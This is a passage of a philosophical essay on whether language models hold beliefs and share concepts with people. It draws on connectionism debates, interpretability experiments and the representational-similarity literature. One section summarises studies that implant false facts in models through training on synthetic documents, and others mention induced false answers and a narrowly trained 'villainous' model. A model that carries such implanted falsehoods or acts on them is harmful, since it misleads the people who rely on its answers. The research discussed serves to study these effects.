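All four weights enter into both calculations. In this case we can still tell which fact each weight came from, because the tower supplied the top row and the Colosseum the bottom one. If we instead use the values (2, 1) for Paris and (1, 2) for Rome, the matrix becomes (1/√2) [[3, 1], [3, −1]], and we can no longer assign each weight to one fact, because every weight is a sum of contributions from both. The 3 at the top left, for example, is 2 from the tower plus 1 from the Colosseum. Each key still retrieves exactly its own value.

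This works because the keys are perpendicular, but pairs of numbers allow only two perpendicular directions. If we looked up a third building with the key (1, 0) in the first matrix, we would get about (0.71, 0.71), an even mixture of Paris and Rome. Large models use lists of thousands of numbers, which allow a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so they can store far more facts with only slight interference.

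### The argument from distributed storage

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, gave the best-known argument that such networks leave no room for beliefs. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Ordinary talk of belief assumes that beliefs are separate states, each with its own content, and that one of them can cause an inference or action while another plays no part.
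2. Networks of a certain kind contain no such states.
3. So if human minds are networks of that kind, people have no beliefs.

They defended only this conditional conclusion and thought it was too early to say whether minds are such networks. These networks store information in a distributed way, and their individual units don't stand for anything in particular. The networks must also model memory itself, not the hardware on which a more traditional kind of memory runs.

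To support the first premise, they describe a man called Henry who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. This seems perfectly possible. In another example, Inspector Clouseau has heard the butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one did.

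For the second premise, they built Network A, which had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 sentences such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have fleas", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It then gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set. They trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and no single part of Network B stored the extra sentence.

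Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur helped produce a particular answer. They added that endlessly many networks could store this information without sharing any feature that we could describe in terms of weights and units. If so, "believes that dogs have fur" would not pick out a real psychological kind.

Someone might accept all this and say that beliefs exist but we were wrong about what they are like, just as astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs are more like caloric, the fluid that scientists once took heat to be, because nothing in the network is similar enough to a belief to count as one. They admit that this is a judgment call.

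### Where separateness might lie

When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and other sentences produce other patterns. So perhaps each belief is a separate pattern of activation. Ramsey and colleagues reply that a pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas most of us have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. A critic could say that the lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these dispositions are not separate in the right way, because nothing in the network corresponds to one being active in an inference while another is idle, as can happen with Clouseau's beliefs.

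Facts could also be separated by direction instead of by individual weight. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a hidden system of separate encoding would seriously undermine their argument, but they see no reason to expect one. The matrix with the mixed weights has such a system. If we subtract the tower's grid from it, all four weights change, the tower's key retrieves nothing, and the Colosseum's key still retrieves Rome, so this small network, like Henry, can lose a single fact. Facts can therefore be separable even when every weight serves many of them. By changing a large model's weights and activations, researchers can now test whether it resembles this matrix.

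Other critics reject the first premise. Bogdan (2015) describes everyday psychology as a social practice of coding, using and sharing information about other people, rather than an early scientific theory of the mind. On his account, this practice is not committed to any particular mental architecture. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes a related point with a comparison to physics. Quantum theory doesn't vindicate our belief in tables and chairs, but it doesn't imply that there are none. Similarly, a theory of networks could fail to vindicate beliefs without implying that there are none.

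Interpretationists can welcome this reply, but they still have to explain Clouseau's case. They might say that he relied on his belief about the hotel if he would not have suspected the butler without it. This test fails if his belief about the train would have led him to the same conclusion a moment later. To find out which belief he used, we would need to interfere with one of them during the inference. Researchers routinely do this to language models, but nobody can do it to Clouseau with any precision.

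Human brains store information in a distributed way too. A memory depends on connections among many nerve cells, and each cell takes part in many memories. Ramsey and colleagues were writing about human beliefs, and their argument, if sound, gives as much reason to doubt that Ana has a belief as to doubt that the model does. Anyone who uses distributed storage to argue that only Ana has beliefs would have to find a relevant difference in how her brain and the model organise what they store.

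### What it takes for a state to carry a content

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three conditions for a state of a network to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong, as when a frog snaps at dirt.

If a probe, which is a simple classifier, can read a feature off a model's activations, the activations carry information about that feature, although the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes accordingly. They can also test for error by inserting the activations for a wrong answer and checking whether the model continues as if that answer were right.

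A state that meets these conditions may still not be a belief. It could represent only a concept, such as Paris, regardless of what the text says about Paris. To represent a proposition, a model must also track how concepts combine, so that it represents "Ana called Luis" and "Luis called Ana" differently. A belief also requires an attitude toward the proposition. The model must treat it as true, not merely as something a character said or a user supposed.

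### Early experiments on single facts

In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, stores facts like the location of the Eiffel Tower. In a method called causal tracing, they ran the model on a prompt about a subject and recorded its activations. They ran it again with random noise added to the numbers for the subject's name, which made the correct answer less likely. Then they restored the original activations one at a time to see which ones made the correct answer more likely again. Averaged over about 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at the last token of the subject's name, in the 15th of 48 layers, recovered 8.7 of those points.

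They then edited one matrix in the middle layers so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The small matrix W shows the principle. To change the tower's value from Paris to Rome, we subtract the old value from the new one, multiply the result by the tower's key, and add it to W:

W′ = W + (new value − old value) × key = (1/√2) [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

All four weights change. The tower's key now retrieves (0, 1), which is Rome, and the Colosseum's key retrieves Rome as before. The actual method includes a correction for keys that overlap.

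The result suggested that researchers can change one fact in a language model with little effect on others, whereas Ramsey and colleagues had seen no serious reason to think that networks like theirs store facts separately. Later work weakened this evidence. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers picked out by causal tracing were hardly better places to edit than others, so tracing may not show where a fact is stored. Other researchers found that edited models often failed to draw the consequences of the new fact. The edit seems to change what the model associates with the words "Eiffel Tower", and that association is not enough to count as a belief about where the tower is.

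Truth probes are meant to detect the attitude instead. Researchers record a model's activations on many true and false sentences and train a probe to tell the true ones from the false ones. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes that did well on ordinary sentences often did no better than chance on their negations, and sometimes worse. This could happen if a probe had learned to detect associated words, such as "Paris" and "France", which also appear together in "Paris is not in France". In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues traced such failures to two directions in the activations. One direction separated true sentences from false ones whether or not they contained "not", while the separation along the other reversed when sentences were negated. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated sentences can learn the first direction and generalise much better.

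Even a perfect truth probe would identify only part of a belief. The researcher supplies a sentence, and the probe detects whether the model marks it as true, but not how the model represents what the sentence says.

Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied how language models combine concepts. When a text says that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, the activations for "Alice" and "France" contain a matching component that links them. When the researchers swapped these components, the model answered as if Alice lived in Thailand. In 2024, Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt used this finding to build propositional probes, which read out complete statements such as "Greg is a nurse". They trained the probes on simple sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. When hidden instructions led the model to give false answers, the probes still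 recovered what the text said. The probes therefore detect something close to a proposition, but they don't show that the model believes it, because a model also has to keep track of who lives where when it reads a novel.

Kenneth Li and colleagues had reported a cleaner case in 2022. They trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Their probes recovered the contents of the squares with an error of 1.7%, and when they changed the activations for a square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This case meets all three conditions. But Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, and it was still unclear whether researchers would find anything similar in a model that answers questions about the world.

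### Concepts across languages

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated parts of the model with a second network that breaks its activations down into "features", each of which tends to respond to something people can recognise. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, along with others specific to each language. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model answered with a word meaning "little" in each language. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did.

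A French prompt and an English prompt can lead to some of the same internal states, which supports the idea that the model represents concepts and not just words. But Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Also, smallness and oppositeness are concepts, and even combined as "the opposite of small" they do not form a proposition.

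In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported a broader set of experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each text token in the vocabulary, they looked for a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that text token at some point. To find these directions for a given layer, they worked out how a small change to an activation there would affect the activations in the final layer, at the same position and later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

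J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activation at this layer)

Applying J to an activation and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, even if it doesn't produce them in this case. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations that a few of these directions can account for the "J-space". They tested it mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

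Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks highly in the middle layers. The researchers measured how far the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model then answered 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unstated step like this, swaps produced the corresponding new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

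Swapping the "France" direction for the "China" direction changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, so the model used the same direction to answer several different questions. Across 16 question types about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. In another test, the model had to give the opposite of 小 ("small") in Chinese. Swapping the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed its answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long").

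"Spider" might only accompany the state that produces the answer. To check this, the researchers built a second representation of each unstated step by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. Only 10 to 15% of the variation in this representation lay in the J-space, but swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the J-space fixed.

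These experiments also come close to the test that Clouseau's case requires. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" ranked highly in both tasks, but only the choice of author depended on it. So in this case it makes sense to say that one state was active in an inference while another was idle, and the researchers could check it. Ramsey and colleagues thought that saying this about a distributed network would make no sense.

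However, "Spanish" is a concept and the state is temporary, whereas Ramsey and colleagues asked about lasting beliefs. Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position. When they did this over enough layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to nearly zero. The model could still answer multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly, but its answers to open trivia questions got much worse. It is therefore unclear how much the J-space contributes when a model simply recalls that the tower is in Paris.

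Gurnee and colleagues point out that their method treats the J-space as a "bag of concepts". A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the model has connected them in the thought that spiders have eight legs. The list would be the same for a model that was considering whether they do. The swaps make it reasonable to say that the model has worked out which animal the prompt is about, but this conclusion depends on the prompt and the answer as well as the state.

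Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, do speak of beliefs. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, read short stories and asked it after each sentence how happy, sad, angry and so on the story was from 0 to 10. They took the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probabilities that the model gave them:

belief in "sad" = (1/10) × sum of i × P(rating i), for i from 0 to 10

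Probes could predict these numbers from the activations for the story alone, before any question about emotions, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pushing the activations in the direction for sadness raised the model's sadness ratings. It also tended to raise its anger ratings and lower its happiness ratings, as we would expect if the model represents related emotions in related directions.

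This is good evidence that the model has graded concepts of emotion and applies them to what it reads. It is less clear that the numbers measure degrees of belief. A model certain that the story is moderately sad gives all its probability to 5 and gets a score of 0.5. A model that can't tell whether the story is a tragedy or a comedy might give half its probability to 0 and half to 10, and get the same score. Bigelow and colleagues also note that their concepts are "unitary and non-compositional" and apply to the story as a whole. A story in which the fox is sad and the hunter is happy could get the same ratings as one in which their emotions are swapped, though different propositions are true in the two stories.

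### Implanted facts

Researchers can also approach belief from the other side, by trying to give a model a new one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, including the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods:

- telling the model in the prompt that the claim is true, with the most convincing of 20 prompts;
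- editing the weights directly, with a more recent method than Meng's;
- training the model further on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that describe a world in which the claim is true.

The researchers tested whether the model used the claim in tasks that did not mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on repairs. Direct editing did badly, as the earlier work on the tower would suggest, while prompting and training on documents mostly succeeded. The researchers also challenged the claim by telling the model that it had been trained on something false and asking it to answer from first principles, and by having a second model argue with it for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the claim, while the model trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

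This method worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. If a person did this, we would hesitate to say either that she believed the law or that she didn't.

Slocum and colleagues also applied truth probes to models given false claims through prompting or training on documents. In both cases, standard probes marked most of the false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But the prompted model would soon drop its claim in an argument, so a "true" reading is not enough to show a settled belief. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell false claims from true ones. These probes identified most of the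 implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones learned from documents, such as false reports of recent events. The researchers note that identifying a falsehood this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it, because the probe might be detecting quirks of the synthetic documents.

Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to finding an attitude to a proposition. The model's answers show which claim it accepts, and the tests under pressure show how firmly it holds to that claim. But each claim came with several paragraphs of background about a world in which it was true, so the implanted belief was not a single one like Henry's. The researchers also had to mix in as many ordinary web pages as synthetic documents and tag the synthetic ones, because otherwise the model tended to mention the new fact when answering unrelated questions. Telling a model something in the prompt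 is more like telling Henry where his keys are, since one sentence is enough, but the resulting state is less robust.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to combine the two. Its method trains a model on synthetic documents, each with the relevant fact stated in a marked block, so that the model might learn to treat anything in the block as established. New facts in the block had more effect than an ordinary prompt, but the model still gave them up more readily under repeated pushback than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

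A model can also state a falsehood because it is playing a role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, who would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They measured the effect with truth probes, on a scale where 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also wrote the characters' false beliefs into the model's replies and then challenged those beliefs.

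| What the researchers did | Shift towards "true" | Defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained the model on a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| Trained it more deeply on a character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% |
| Made it broadly villainous through narrow training on bad examples | 0.28 | 56% |

The first kind of training made the model identify itself as the character 98% of the time, so a model can speak consistently as Darwin with hardly any change in the probe readings. The villainous model is not directly comparable with the others, because its shift concerns falsehoods about historical atrocities rather than outdated science. Still, the model in the middle row defended its character's errors most of the time although its probe readings had moved only slightly, so behaviour can change without a similar change in probe readings.

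Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model takes it to be true. Their figures give this worry some support. After the first kind of training, falsehoods that the characters would have believed scored 0.43, which means they had scored about 0.38 before it. A probe that responded only to what the model takes to be true should have scored them near 0, unless the model was unsure about them. A probe that partly measures how often people have said something would give them a middling score, since many people once wrote, for example, that the aether carries light. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is both true and very often said, so a high score for it is compatible with either explanation.

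## Comparing contents across different minds and networks

Researchers who have found the direction for "spider" in one model cannot look for the same direction in another, because the two networks may have different numbers of units. Even networks of the same size usually use their units differently if they start training from different random weights. Ana's brain shares no units with any of them. If her concept of Paris is like the model's, the two must be alike in something other than which units are active.

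The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that concepts are places in a space of activity patterns, a view called state-space semantics. If a network has three units, each pattern of activity consists of three numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. Training tends to bring the patterns for similar things closer together. *Neurosemantics* (Churchland 2007) extends the view to regions and paths as well as single points. One of its examples is an imaginary network that learns to sort photographs of faces into four families. Each family gets its own region, and the region's content depends on where it lies in relation to the other three.

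### When two spaces are the same

In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore renewed a challenge to this view that they had first made in 1992. We can't interpret a position in a space until we know what the dimensions stand for. Nearby points may represent faces that look alike if one dimension stands for nose width, but not if we replace nose width with the body weight of the face's owner. So before we can say that Ana and the model have a concept in the same place, we have to say that their spaces have the same dimensions. But "nose width" is itself a content, so to say that both spaces have that dimension, we would already need to know when two systems share a content.

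People's dimensions seem to differ too. Suppose two people have the same concept of Nebraska, except that one thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. Only the first person has a dimension for distance from that city. Fodor and Lepore point out that the theory doesn't define similarity between spaces with different dimensions, so we can't use it to measure how alike these two concepts are. Earlier holistic theories of content had the same problem.

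The dimensions don't have to match if we compare the distances between points instead of the points themselves, as Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed. Churchland adopted their method in a reply to Fodor and Lepore the same year, and they published a longer version in 2000. It works like this:

1. Choose some items, such as colour samples or words, and present each of them to both systems.
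2. Record the pattern of activity that each item produces in each system.
3. Within each system, compute the distance between the patterns for every pair of items. For n items there are n(n − 1)/2 distances.
4. Write the two lists of distances in the same order and correlate them. The correlation is 1 if the distances in one list rise in exact step with those in the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

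Here is an invented case with three items:

| Pair | Person | Network | Network with dog and cat swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| dog–car | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| cat–car | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Each distance in the network is twice the person's, so the correlation is exactly 1. The larger size of the network's space doesn't affect this, and it wouldn't matter if the network had a thousand units and the person's brain had billions. But as the last column shows, swapping the network's "dog" and "cat" labels also leaves every distance, and therefore the correlation, unchanged. So we can't tell from the distances alone which of the two points means *dog*.

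### Networks that learned colours

Laakso and Cottrell tried their method on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave different networks the same samples in four codes, which they likened to the sense organs of different species. One code listed the intensity of the light at 12 wavelengths. Another gave each sample only a three-digit serial number, which carried some information about colour because the samples were numbered in colour order. Every network had three hidden units between its input and output, and each pair of networks yielded 196,251 distances to compare.

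Networks that used the same code but started from different random weights had correlations above 0.87. Correlations were also above 0.8 between networks that used any two of the three codes based on wavelengths. A second experiment used networks with one to ten hidden units. Those with one or two failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks of different sizes that used the same code had an average correlation of 0.93. Their distances correlated only weakly with those in the input, averaging 0.23 for the wavelength code.

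These results show how to compare systems with different numbers of units. They are weaker evidence that the networks came to share contents on their own, because training required all of them to sort the same samples into the same five groups. If two networks place all the reds close together and far from all the blues, many of their distances will agree even if they arrange the shades within each group differently.

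The second experiment also produced a much lower correlation, about 0.3, between networks trained on wavelengths and networks trained on serial numbers. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this mainly to shorter training, yet both kinds of network had learned to sort the colours. If two people applied "red" and "blue" to the same things, we would hardly conclude from a correlation of 0.3 that they meant different things by these words. A high correlation may be evidence of shared content, but shared content doesn't seem to require one.

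### Units and meanings

Fodor and Lepore were not satisfied, because they had asked about the dimensions of a space of meanings and the method compares spaces of neural activity. A neuron's level of activity is not the same thing as how animate someone thinks rocks are. They argue that even a perfect way of matching brain states between brains of different sizes need not match contents. For example, a pattern of activity in a small brain might make an animal flee. If we build the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, into a larger brain, the pattern may no longer make the animal do anything, since its effects depend on what else those neurons connect to.

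This is a good reason to look at what a pattern does as well as where it lies, as researchers do when they change a model's activations and watch the output. But the objection is weaker against views on which single neurons don't represent anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Shea holds that clusters of patterns carry content, rather than individual units or patterns. Two networks with different numbers of units can have the same clusters, so an extra neuron need not add an extra dimension of meaning.

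Francisco Calvo Garzón raised another difficulty, which the encyclopedia calls "truly deep". Two people know quite different things about their grandmothers, such as their names, ages and characters. If everything they know affects the position of the concept *grandmother*, the two positions will be far apart, though both people plainly have the concept. A supporter of the theory could compare only how *grandmother* relates to general concepts such as *mother*, *woman* and *old*. But the distances between concepts don't show which relations matter to the content, so the supporter would need another way to select them.

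### Which point means dog

Laakso and Cottrell matched points in one network to points in another by the colour sample that produced each. Churchland had hoped to explain meaning by what is inside the thinker, and a critic, Evan Tiffany, objected that using the samples as labels reintroduced the outside world. Churchland replied that the labels are unnecessary if the points are arranged irregularly. In his four-family example, the typical faces form a solid with four corners and edges of different lengths. To match two copies of this solid, we line up their longest edges and rotate one copy around that edge, trying mirror images as well, until we find the only position in which all the corners coincide.

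Adding a fourth item, *wolf*, helps tell dogs from cats. Suppose the person's distances from *wolf* are 1.5 to dog, 2 to cat and 5 to car, and the network's are again twice as large. Swapping the network's "dog" and "cat" now puts its "dog" further from "wolf" than its "cat", which doesn't fit the person's distances. But the correlation falls only from 1 to about 0.99, so with noisy measurements and few items, a wrong matching could easily score higher than the right one.

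Churchland accepts that a symmetrical arrangement of points would allow two equally good translations, but he thinks such symmetry is extremely unlikely in a large network. If two irregular arrangements are only similar, he would choose the matching that leaves their points closest together and say that the matched points have similar but not identical meanings.

Rishi Jha and colleagues showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) that something like this works on a large scale. They used embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. One set of lists came from each of two models, and the two sets came from different texts, so there were no matching pairs to learn from. Jha and colleagues trained a translator to meet two main requirements: its translations should be indistinguishable from the second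 model's real lists, and translating a list there and back should return the original.

In the best cases, the translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the second model's own lists for the same texts, where 1 means identical direction. The translator could also match more than 8,000 shuffled lists with their counterparts without a mistake. This is strong evidence that the geometry of such spaces is irregular enough to determine which lists correspond. However, the embedding models all learned from large amounts of human text, much of it probably the same, so we can't infer that a brain's space would match as well.

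Even a unique matching doesn't determine what the points are about. If Twin Earth has creatures that look and behave just like dogs but are a different species, the points for "dog" in a network from Earth and a network from Twin Earth could match perfectly. Churchland accepts this consequence. He thinks the content of a concept is the way it portrays the world, and a portrayal has no automatic connection with any particular thing. He compares his account with what others call narrow content. So his method could show that Ana and the model portray Paris similarly, but whether they portray the same city would depend on something else.

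### Do networks converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are becoming more alike as they improve, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They reason that a photograph of a dog on a beach and the caption "a dog on a beach" have a common cause, so a network has to represent more of the same world to get better at modelling either one.

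One test gave about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models. For each item, the researchers found the ten nearest neighbours in each model's space and counted how many were the same. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. The highest average share of neighbours in common was about 0.16, or between one and two of the ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

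Huh and colleagues left open whether a score of 0.16 shows strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the difference unexplained. The answer also depends on which pictures are compared. Among a thousand varied pictures, the nearest neighbours of a dog on a beach may just be other animals or other beaches. Two models could agree on those neighbours without agreeing on anything as specific as whether the dog is running or asleep. A larger collection, with hundreds of dogs on beaches, would be a harder test.

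In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because they are larger. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that the items no longer corresponded, measured the similarity again, and used the result as a baseline. After this correction, the convergence largely disappeared on measures of the overall shape of the spaces. Significant agreement remained about which items are near neighbours, but not about how far apart they are.

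Churchland's theory relies on the distances between all of a network's concepts. If models trained on pictures and models trained on text match mainly in which concepts lie close together, both may place *dog* near *wolf* but differ in how either relates to *car* or *justice*. That might still be enough to match many of their concepts, but by Churchland's standard the contents would only be similar.

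### Human judgments of similarity

Comparing a model with a person is harder because we can't directly measure the distances between a person's concepts. Psychologists often use an odd-one-out task instead. If someone is shown a dog, a cat and a car and picks the car, we learn that dog and cat are closer to each other for that person than either is to the car.

In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues gave this task to language models and to models that also process images, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, and compared the results with those from people. They used 1,854 everyday objects, which can form more than a billion sets of three, and collected 4.7 million of the models' choices. They described each object with 66 numbers, chosen so that objects the models tended to keep together had similar numbers. People could make sense of many of the 66 dimensions, for instance as being an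 animal or being food, and the objects formed clusters much like those in human judgments.

The models relied more than people did on what kind of thing an object was and less on how it looked. These models are now old, and newer ones may differ less from people. A model trained on what people say about dogs and cars could also choose the way people do by predicting their answers. The test therefore shows that the models had access to much of the structure of human concepts, but not that they used that structure for anything else.

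*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), by Chen Shani and colleagues, compared how language models and people group concepts, using data from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. The data covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. The models' representations of the words formed groups that matched the human categories much better than chance, but they matched human judgments of typicality poorly. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and distances between the representations often failed to reflect such judgments.

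Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off between economy and detail. A grouping is economical if a short description is enough to say roughly what each item is like, and it loses detail if the items within a group differ a lot. By their measure, the models balanced the two more efficiently than people did. Shani and colleagues suggest that people keep distinctions that look wasteful on this measure because they need them for other purposes, such as reasoning and dealing with new situations.

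Differences in typicality may not be differences in content. Someone who grew up in Antarctica might think of the penguin first when asked to name a bird, but she would still agree with Ana that robins and penguins are both birds, and they would mean the same thing by it. The finding shows that a model can draw the boundaries of a category much as we do while arranging its members differently. A theory on which every distance affects meaning would count this different arrangement as a difference in meaning.

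### Comparisons with brain recordings

Neuroscientists face the same problem as Churchland, since no one can say which unit of a model corresponds to which nerve cell or small volume of tissue in a brain scan. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) made comparing similarities a general method for relating models to brains. Researchers also often fit a mapping, a formula that predicts brain activity from a model's activations, on some items and test it on others.

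In 2024, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues mapped a language model's activations to brain activity. They recorded from a region of the frontal lobe involved in language while three patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain listened to a half-hour podcast. They fitted the mapping on some of the podcast's words and used it to predict the brain's response to the others. The predictions were better than chance, which suggests that a new word's relations to familiar words are partly alike in the model and the brain.

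In a 2025 paper, Adrien Doerig and colleagues compared human brain activity with a language model's representations of the same scenes. Eight people viewed thousands of photographs of everyday scenes in a brain scanner, and the researchers gave the model written captions of those photographs. Scenes whose captions the model represented similarly tended to produce similar activity in the higher visual areas of the brain. Because the people saw pictures and the model processed only words, the match can't come from the physical form of the input and presumably comes from what the scenes contained.

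Such scores are easy to misread. Brain activity changes slowly, so two moments close together in a recording look alike whatever the person is hearing. In some earlier work, researchers picked test items at random from the whole recording, so many were right next to items used to fit the formula. When Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined several widely used sets of recordings this way in 2024, a crude feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted the brain activity better than the language models did. Keeping whole stretches of the recording out of the fitting and testing on those avoids this problem.

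Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that similarity scores can also mislead researchers about mechanism. If one system sorts fruit by colour and another by size, a test using only cherries, strawberries and watermelons won't reveal the difference. The red fruits are also the small ones, so both systems will put the cherries near the strawberries and far from the watermelons, and their distances will correlate well. Adding large red apples and small green grapes would show that the systems differ. A high score is therefore better evidence of shared content if the researchers chose items that distinguish between the features the systems are likely to use.

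These comparisons mostly concern concepts or whole scenes. Ana asserts that one thing is in another, but a model could place "Eiffel Tower" very near "Paris" while representing only that the two often occur together.

### Why similar may not be enough

Suppose better experiments showed that Ana's concept of Paris and the model's are 90% alike on some good measure. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists would be satisfied with that, since they doubt that any two people have identical concepts. Fodor and Lepore reply that even if we know how to measure similarity, it can't serve the purposes for which we need sameness of content.

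Their main argument concerns truth. If "is dead" meant only something similar to being dead, then "Nixon is dead" might be true even if he were only in a coma on his deathbed, since that is rather like being dead. Similarly, if "Paris" in the model's sentence meant anything sufficiently similar to Paris, the sentence would have been true of a tower in Lyon, since Lyon is like Paris in many ways. Calling the sentence only "roughly true" doesn't help, because dogs are similar to cats but it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats.

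Fodor and Lepore make the same point about explaining what people do. We explain why Luis went to Paris by saying that he wanted to see the Eiffel Tower and believed it was in Paris. The explanation fails if his desire was about the Eiffel Tower but his belief was only about something similar, such as the replica in Las Vegas. They add that things are always similar in some particular respect, and that the choice of respect can matter a great deal, since a landscape with a tiger in it may look almost exactly like one without.

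Two contents can also each resemble a third without resembling each other. In an example from Fodor and Lepore, the word "cat" partly resembles the sentence "The leopard is on the mat" in meaning, since both involve a feline. The leopard sentence partly resembles "The explosion caused a lot of damage", since both involve something dangerous, but "cat" has little to do with explosions.

The same is true of Laakso and Cottrell's measure. If Ana's distances correlate with the model's at r₁, and the model's correlate with Luis's at r₂, the lowest possible correlation between Ana's and Luis's is

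r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If Ana's and Luis's concepts each have a correlation of 0.8 with the model's, the correlation between Ana's and Luis's could be as low as 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Both could therefore have concepts much like the model's without having concepts much like each other's. This is why a minimum correlation can't define sameness of content, and neither can a minimum number of shared inferences.

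These arguments are convincing against anyone who wants to replace truth conditions with similarities, but weaker against someone who thinks that similar concepts can refer to exactly the same thing. Fodor and Lepore themselves note that supporters of similarity usually keep the ordinary, exact notion of what a word applies to. If "Paris" refers to Paris because of the word's history, Ana's sentence and the model's can be true in exactly the same circumstances, however much their concepts of Paris differ. The similarities would then help explain how each uses the word, and the history would explain which city it refers to. Churchland can't give this answer without changing his theory, because he denies that reference has the central role.

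### The same for a purpose

Another reply is that people don't ordinarily use "the same" to mean strict identity. Ana and her colleague can drive the same car though each owns one, if "the same car" means the same model. On this view, what counts as the same depends on why we are asking. Suppose Ana says the lift is broken and the chatbot prints that it is closed for cleaning. A visitor who wants to know whether she has to take the stairs can fairly say that they told her the same thing, but a technician who wants to know whether to bring his tools can't, because only Ana reported a fault.

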